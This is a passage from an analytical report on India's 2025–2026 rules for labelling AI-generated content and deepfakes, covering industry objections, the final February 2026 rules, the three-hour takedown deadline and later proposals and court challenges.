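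SFLC.in pointed to an Election Commission advisory of 24 October 2025 as an alternative. The Commission told political parties and candidates to label synthetic campaign material, keep records of who made it, and take down unlawful impersonations within three hours of noticing them or receiving a report. This avoids the detection problem because the duty falls on people who know how they made their own material. It would not help with anonymous fraudsters, who are hard to hold to such a duty.

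### What verification would cost

An unnamed executive close to Meta warned in the newspaper Mint that India risked becoming "the most expensive nation to run social media platforms on" (Das, 2025, *Move to label all AI on social media faces pushback*). The executive gave no figure and did not compare India with any other country. The remark is not a statement by Meta.

The executive complained partly about having to tag "every piece of content" with watermarks and metadata. The draft did not require that, but platforms would have had to ask users about every post and check it, which could well be expensive.

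Google had not yet filed comments when Mint published *Move to tag social media AI content runs into resistance* (2025) on 8 November. An unnamed executive aware of the company's plans pointed to YouTube's new content policy, which defines significantly modified synthetic content. YouTube had also expanded early trials of a tool for detecting AI likenesses. These examples show that a large platform can define the difference between minor and significant edits and build some detection tools, but not that it can check every upload, because looking for copies of particular people's faces is a much narrower task.

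Nasscom worried that uniform requirements could disproportionately burden startups and small businesses because their resources are limited, according to Werner's summary for BABL AI. DSCI had similar concerns about smaller platforms and creators. This argument is stronger against rule 3(3), which had no size threshold and would have covered a three-person startup with an image generator, than against rule 4(1A), which applied only above five million registered users in India. Still, in a country of 1.4 billion people, a company could pass that threshold with far fewer resources than Meta.

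BSA, AVIA and DSCI included no estimate of compliance costs in their published texts, and press accounts of IAMAI's and Nasscom's positions give none either. The cost would depend heavily on how much human review platforms used. At 30 seconds for each of the 950,000 flags in the example, staff would need about 7,900 hours, or nearly 1,000 eight-hour shifts. Applying labels automatically would be far cheaper, but 475,000 genuine items would then carry a wrong label until someone appealed. Basis Point Insight's *India's Proposed AI Labelling Rules Won't Stop Deepfakes*, an opinion piece against the draft, suggested a pilot programme with measurable outcomes, which could have supplied the missing cost figures.

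### BSA's case for business software and upstream developers

BSA was more concerned with who in the supply chain should have to label content. Suppose one company develops an image model, a second builds it into a design app, and an advertising agency uses the app to make a poster. The broad wording of rule 3(3) could have covered both the model developer and the app maker.

BSA wanted the rules to state that a company supplying AI tools is not responsible for labelling when other companies use those tools to provide services. It argued that the supplier has limited influence over what end users do. It also argued that business software poses little risk to user safety and public order, because it has fewer and different users and does not serve consumers directly.

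The app maker is better placed to add a visible label because it controls what users see and download, but the model developer may be better placed to add an invisible watermark. If a thousand apps use the same model, the developer can build in one watermark for all of them, while BSA's approach could leave each app maker to arrange its own. Many of these app makers might be the startups that Nasscom wanted to protect.

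BSA was also inconsistent about who should take over the duty. Its summary assigns the duty to companies that provide AI tools and services to downstream users, which in the example means the app maker. Its formal recommendation assigns it to "the entities that use AI tools to generate content", which could mean the advertising agency. The difference matters because the agency may not be an intermediary, in which case the IT Rules' due diligence duties would not apply to it.

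The proposed exclusion for content generated "within enterprise business environments" has a similar weakness. It could cover both a synthetic training video that stays inside a company, which is unlikely to mislead the public, and a realistic advertisement that an agency makes with the same software and shows to millions of people. Exempting only content that stays inside the business would address BSA's concern without exempting the advertisement.

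### Krishnan's reply and the call for stronger duties

S. Krishnan of the IT ministry played down the disagreement in a December 2025 interview with the news agency PTI, carried by Business Standard. Krishnan called the industry "fairly responsible" and said there had been no serious pushback against labelling. According to Krishnan, the industry mainly asked for a clear distinction between material changes and routine technical enhancements. Krishnan was willing to accommodate that, but warned that using AI to change two or three words in a real conversation could alter its whole meaning.

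This is a fair description of the industry's attitude to labelling in general, but not of its response to the draft as a whole. DSCI welcomed rule 3(3) "in principle" and BSA welcomed the ministry's initiative, but IAMAI had called the draft "unimplementable". Less than two weeks before Krishnan's interview was published, the organisers of The Dialogue's roundtable said that digital platforms, creators and others had raised "strong objections" to blanket labelling, Lokmat Times reported. Krishnan also said that the government was asking companies only to label content, omitting the duty to verify declarations.

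Krishnan said on 20 January 2026 that the affected firms had the technical means to comply, Rediff Money's *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation* (2026) reports. This is a reasonable answer for the companies behind ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which Krishnan named, because they would be marking the output of their own tools. It is less convincing for material made elsewhere, because even a very large company has to rely on imperfect detection to identify it. Krishnan later acknowledged in an interview, published as The Federal's *Centre plans new law to counter AI deepfake menace, says MeitY Secretary*, that new AI tools were producing deepfakes that are hard to detect.

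IT for Change (2025), an Indian digital rights organisation, agreed with the industry that detection was unreliable but wanted platforms to do more. It told the ministry that people who intend to deceive would not declare their content. It also argued that if safe harbour depended on installing an imperfect detector, platforms could use the detector as an excuse for letting harmful content circulate.

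IT for Change therefore asked for additional duties on large platforms:

- "circuit breakers" that slow the spread of harmful synthetic content;
- limits on posting and earning money for accounts that repeatedly share it;
- regular assessments of whether recommendation algorithms amplify it;
- published figures on how long platforms take to label and remove it, broken down by language;
- trained human moderators who understand local languages and context.

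With circuit breakers, someone would still have to decide which posts are harmful, but the task could be more manageable if platforms concentrated their checks on posts that were spreading quickly. A moderator could then examine a suspicious video before most of its potential audience had seen it, without having to check millions of posts that hardly anyone would watch.

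## The February 2026 rules and the industry's response since

MeitY published the final rules in the official gazette on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force on 20 February. The trade bodies got a narrower definition and no minimum label size, but MeitY kept platform verification. It also cut the time platforms have to obey an order to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three, a change the October draft had not proposed.

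### The requests and the final text

The table compares the main requests from November 2025 with the text that MeitY published.

| Request | Who made it | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | IAMAI | Separate definition and duties for SGI | Refused |
| Exclude routine edits | IAMAI, BSA, AVIA | Excludes edits that do not materially change the meaning | Met |
| Label only misleading or harmful content | BSA, AVIA | Label required on all lawful SGI | Refused |
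| Drop the ten percent minimum | BSA, AVIA | "Prominent" label of no fixed size | Met |
| Accept machine-readable marks instead of a visible label | BSA | Visible label and metadata both required | Refused |
| Accept C2PA as a way of complying | BSA | Metadata or another suitable provenance mechanism, where technically feasible; no standard named | Partly met |
| Drop the ban on enabling removal of marks | BSA | Ban kept | Refused |
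| Keep notice and action instead of checks before publication | DSCI | Declaration, verification and label required before publication | Refused |
| Vary duties by risk | DSCI | Unlawful SGI blocked, other SGI labelled | Partly met |
| Exempt content made inside businesses | BSA | No general exemption, but routine documents and training materials excluded | Partly met |
| Free AI suppliers from labelling when other companies use their tools | BSA | No distinction by place in the supply chain | Refused |
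| Exempt broadcasters' and publishers' content | AVIA | No exemption | Refused |

AMCHAM India credited the consultation with the changes and called it "substantive, not performative". The trade bodies may well have influenced MeitY, but the overlap between their requests and the final text does not prove that they did. WITNESS and IGAP, which do not represent the industry, had also criticised the definition as too broad.

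### A narrower definition and a duty to block

SGI must now be audio or visual material that seems real and depicts an "individual or event" in a way that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. This definition excludes text, as MeitY confirmed in published answers, according to Mondaq's *Decoding the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*. It may also exclude a realistic AI-generated picture of an empty flat in a rental advertisement, which shows no person and arguably no event but could still mislead a tenant.

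The first exclusion covers "routine or good-faith" editing, and its examples include colour adjustment and noise reduction, the two edits IAMAI had raised. The edit must not materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the original. Removing traffic noise from an interview would therefore be exempt, but removing the sound of a crowd booing a politician probably would not.

BSA and AVIA had wanted a deception test to decide which content needed a label, but MeitY used one to decide what companies must block. Under rule 3(3)(a)(i), an intermediary that offers tools for making or sharing SGI must use technical measures to stop users from creating or sharing unlawful SGI. This includes SGI that falsely depicts a person or event "in a manner that is likely to deceive".

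This makes it more serious to mispredict how a picture will be used, because wrongly blocking a harmless picture prevents the user from making it, while wrongly labelling it only annoys them. Realistic satire is especially difficult because the rules contain no exception for it and do not specify whether a clear label would stop a satirical video from being "likely to deceive".

### Labels, metadata and verification

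MeitY dropped the ten percent minimum but made the marking duty stricter. The draft had required a label or an embedded identifier, while the final rule requires both a label and embedded metadata. Only the metadata requirement is qualified by the words "to the extent technically feasible".

AMCHAM India interprets this qualification generously. It suggests that a platform making good-faith efforts is not in breach if it cannot embed metadata without disrupting its existing workflows. But embedding metadata can be disruptive and still be technically feasible, so a company that relied on this interpretation would be taking a risk.

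MeitY also widened rule 3(3) to cover services that let people publish, transmit or share SGI, as well as those that let people make it. AMCHAM India thinks the rule now reaches social networks, messaging apps and cloud storage. If so, a small social network would have to label synthetic videos made elsewhere, even though rule 4(1A), which provides for user declarations and checks, applies only to the largest platforms. The small network might have no way of knowing which videos to label.

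MeitY did not resolve the main ambiguity for the largest platforms. Rule 4(1A) still combines a duty to take reasonable measures with wording that reads like a guarantee. A new rule 2(1B) protects the safe harbour of platforms that remove content after automated tools detect a violation, but it does not mention platforms that add labels.

Businesses benefited somewhat from the exclusion for documents, presentations and training materials, which applies as long as nobody creates a false document or record. The exclusion would probably cover an internal training video but not a realistic advertisement, so it avoids the main weakness of BSA's proposed exemption.

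### Three hours to remove content

Rule 3(1)(d) requires an intermediary to remove unlawful information within three hours of a court order or government notice, whether or not AI produced it. AMCHAM India's summary wrongly limits the three-hour deadline to synthetic content and gives 36 hours for everything else.

MeitY also shortened the deadlines for acting on user complaints. According to *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, platforms now have two hours instead of 24 to act on complaints about nudity, impersonation and similar material, and seven days instead of 15 for general complaints.

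The October draft did not change the 36-hour deadline, as the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, pointed out in a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association based in Washington, made the same complaint in *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026). The November submissions therefore could not have addressed the deadline change, which later caused the most argument.

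The government's directive gave no reason for the new deadline, according to Aaj English's *India tightens grip on social media with new three-hour takedown rule*. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, offered one in an interview for ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026). Singh referred to Grok, the chatbot built into X, which people had used to make sexualised images of women and minors without consent. If a platform removes such an image after 36 hours, he said, "the damage is done". The government had sent X a formal notice about Grok in early January, after the consultation closed, which may explain why the deadline appeared so late.

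Singh argued that platforms could remove content instantly, since they already take down copyrighted cricket clips within minutes. T.V. Ramachandran, president of the Broadband India Forum (BIF), whose patron members include Meta and Google, told ThePrint that two to three hours "may not be feasible" because each request goes through internal checks and approvals.

Deleting a post takes seconds once an order identifies it, and Singh is right that large platforms can do this. Ramachandran was talking about the checks before deletion, which take longer and give a company its chance to notice that an order is invalid or covers lawful speech. An industry expert who spoke to ThePrint anonymously called three hours "doable" because platforms already meet similar deadlines during elections. The expert described clicking the link in the government's email and taking the post down, which leaves no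 time for review.

The two-hour deadline for complaints is harder to defend on Singh's reasoning. A complaint comes from a user, before any court or official has made a decision, so the platform has to judge whether an image is an impersonation or an obvious joke.

ThePrint reported that a "stop-the-clock" compromise was informally gaining support, under which a platform would temporarily restrict a post while reviewing it fully. This would limit the spread of a harmful deepfake without requiring a final decision in three hours, but a lawful post about breaking news could lose most of its audience during the review.

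Meta at first declined to comment on the new deadline. A week after the rules appeared, its vice president Rob Sherman said the deadline might be difficult to meet, according to Motilal Oswal's news digest *Meta flags concerns with India's three-hour content takedown rule* (2026).

### Ten days to prepare

Companies had ten days between publication and enforcement. They raised this at a closed-door meeting with MeitY, according to unnamed people cited in ThePrint's *Govt refuses to dilute AI content rules* (2026). S. Krishnan reportedly left about 20 minutes into the roughly half-hour meeting, after telling representatives of Meta, Google, ShareChat and others that the government would not reconsider the rules.

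Officials argued that companies had been able to prepare since October because the core of the framework had not changed. That is reasonable for labels and declarations, for which companies had about four months' warning, but not for the three-hour deadline, which they first saw on 10 February.

ShareChat, an Indian social media company, asked about watermarks and whether the same requirements applied to content cross-posted from other platforms. Officials replied that a platform that receives a takedown order must take the content down. Their reply did not answer the question, which matters because a video may lose its label or metadata when it is reposted on another platform.

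IAMAI, BIF and the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum also made submissions. ThePrint's sources said they broadly supported regulating deepfakes but were concerned about unclear definitions and the timetable. BIF reportedly did not contest the provisions strongly at the meeting, although its president had criticised the deadline on the record.

MeitY was more flexible about enforcement than about the text of the rules. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026) reports that officials told the Economic Times platforms would get time to integrate labelling technology before strict enforcement began. In return, companies would have to be ready to show the government that their tools worked. This informal grace period helps platforms, but the legal duty still applied from 20 February, so a platform sued over an unlabelled deepfake could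 not safely rely on the delay.

AMCHAM India, an American trade association, called the amendments "commendable" and asked for deadlines that vary with a company's size and capacity and the content's risk. It also asked whether platforms had to deal with synthetic content posted before the rules took effect. CCIA, the other American trade association, instead wanted India to pause the rules and reopen the consultation.

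CCIA's procedural complaint about the deadlines is strong, but CCIA overstated its case elsewhere. It listed labelling among the duties missing from the draft, although labelling was the draft's main subject. It also gave AI-generated text as an example of content that companies cannot reliably detect, but the final definition does not cover text.

### BSA's letter of March 2026

On 27 March, BSA wrote to MeitY asking it to review the amendments within three to five months. BSA again opposed mandatory visible watermarks, saying they create "a false sense of security", but did not repeat its 2025 argument that visible marks would make Indian works less competitive. It also asked MeitY to exclude text and business-to-business services. Of the two, the final definition already excluded only text.

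BSA was clearer about who should mark content than it had been in 2025, when it gave two different answers. In the letter, it assigns the duty to the developer of an AI system, meaning a finished application, and exempts the developer of the underlying model. In the earlier poster example, the maker of the design app would have to add the provenance information, but the model developer and the advertising agency would not.

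BSA's reason for exempting model developers is only partly convincing. BSA wrote in the primer attached to the letter that developers "lack the technical ability" to mark content generated through other companies' applications. That may be true when an app maker downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. But many app makers send each prompt to the model developer's servers, and the developer could add a watermark to the finished picture before sending it back.

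WITNESS (2025) had taken the opposite view during the consultation. Its executive director, Sam Gregory, called for transparency and accountability "through every stage of the AI pipeline". Marking content at several stages would also provide a backup if one company failed to mark it.

The primer's proposed ban on stripping provenance information is consistent with BSA's 2025 position. It is clearer than MeitY's ban on enabling removal in one respect, because it would plainly cover a platform that discards metadata when it processes an upload. However, BSA made an exception for "security concerns" without defining them, and it left the proposed ban out of the short list of recommendations in the letter itself.

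BSA conceded in the primer that "no bad actor is likely to label their deepfakes as fake", and considered it more important to help honest people prove that their content is authentic. The February rules do little for this because they require labels and metadata only on synthetic content, so a journalist with genuine footage gets no credential from them.

### The continuous label

On 21 April, less than four weeks after BSA's letter, MeitY proposed a stricter visible label. It added a change to rule 3(3)(a)(ii) to the further set of draft amendments it had published on 30 March. The rule would require "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label throughout the content, instead of "prominent visibility" (ThePrint, *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline*, 2026). MeitY extended the deadline for comments from 29 April to 7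 May.

The proposal would specify how long a label must stay on screen, which neither the October draft nor the February rules did. A label shown for the first three seconds of a one-minute video would no longer be enough. MeitY did not bring back a minimum size, so a small but readable mark in the corner could comply.

Anyone can remove an opening notice by trimming the first few seconds of a video, but a continuous label that is part of the picture stays in every excerpt.

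The cost depends largely on that last condition. A platform can display a label over a video in its own player fairly cheaply, but the label is missing if someone downloads the original file. To build the label into the picture, the platform has to process the video again, which costs more, and the label then permanently covers part of the image.

The proposed wording is harder to apply to videos that mix genuine and AI-generated footage, because it does not specify whether "the content" means the AI-generated part or the whole video. If a ten-minute news report contains a five-second AI-generated reconstruction, the first reading requires a label for only those five seconds. The second keeps the label up during nearly ten minutes of genuine footage and may lead viewers to doubt it.

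The words that MeitY proposed to replace concern visual displays, and text is outside the definition. Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore described the proposal too broadly when it said it covered photographs, audio, text and video. The separate requirement for a spoken notice before an audio clip appears unaffected.

### Binding advisories

The March draft also added rule 3(4), which would make compliance with any written advisory, direction, code of practice or guideline from MeitY part of a platform's due diligence. MeitY often issues advisories telling platforms how it expects them to behave, but according to ThePrint (2026), no rule had until now made safe harbour depend on following them. The change could eventually matter more to platforms than the label. MeitY would have to state the legal basis and scope of each document and keep it consistent with the Act and the rules.

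With this power, MeitY could try to set a label size or a minimum accuracy for detectors through a guideline, without amending the rules. DSCI and AMCHAM India had both asked for clearer technical standards, and rule 3(4) would let MeitY provide them quickly. But a company that ignored a standard it disagreed with would risk losing its safe harbour, and the draft conditions do not include public consultation.

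The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, opposed the March draft. GNI (2026) rejected MeitY's description of the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural" and warned that they could expand censorship and weaken privacy. It said several of its members had raised their own concerns.

### Events since comments closed

In August, an unnamed official said that MeitY might issue the rule on binding advisories separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). By early December 2026, neither that rule nor the continuous label requirement appeared to have become law.

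Some newspapers mistakenly reported the February rules' three-hour takedown deadline as a proposal, including in *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (The New Indian Express, 2026) and *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026). The official statement they covered described rules already in force. The minister Jitin Prasada had told the lower house of Parliament that platforms now had to act within three hours, according to the agency report *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (Prokerala, 2026).

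MeitY has continued to issue advisories. In October it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests and to add labels and context (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). Under rule 3(4), a platform that ignored such a request could have risked losing its safe harbour.

The recent court challenges concern content blocking rather than labelling. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) reported on 19 November that the Delhi High Court had asked for responses to LiveLaw's own petition. The site wants Instagram to restore two videos about Supreme Court proceedings and is contesting mandatory automated blocking. On 25 November Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, filed a petition against MeitY, the home ministry and Meta, alleging that Meta's systems suppress lawful political speech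 (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*).

*Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* (Jha, 2026) reports that Jain is challenging the legal requirement to find and block content with automated tools. This is probably rule 4(4), which covers child sexual abuse material, depictions of rape and identical copies of content that a platform has already removed under an official order. Large platforms previously had only to "endeavour" to use such tools, but since February they have been required to. An order against one video can therefore lead a platform to block every copy, including one in a news report.

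The petition also alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts. If so, Meta went well beyond the rule, which only requires platforms to look for identical copies. This would also fit CCIA's prediction that platforms would remove too much in order to protect their safe harbour. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

Two older disputes concern who may order removals. In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging the Sahyog portal and an October 2025 amendment on takedown orders (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*, 2026). In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify an instruction to join the portal (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). The shorter deadline makes both cases more important, because a platform now has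 very little time to question an order before obeying it.

On 2 December, a week after Jain's petition, newspapers reported a MeitY advisory asking platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) adds that the advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, a separate power. Users who receive a notice can at least learn the alleged violation and challenge it, though only after the post is taken down.
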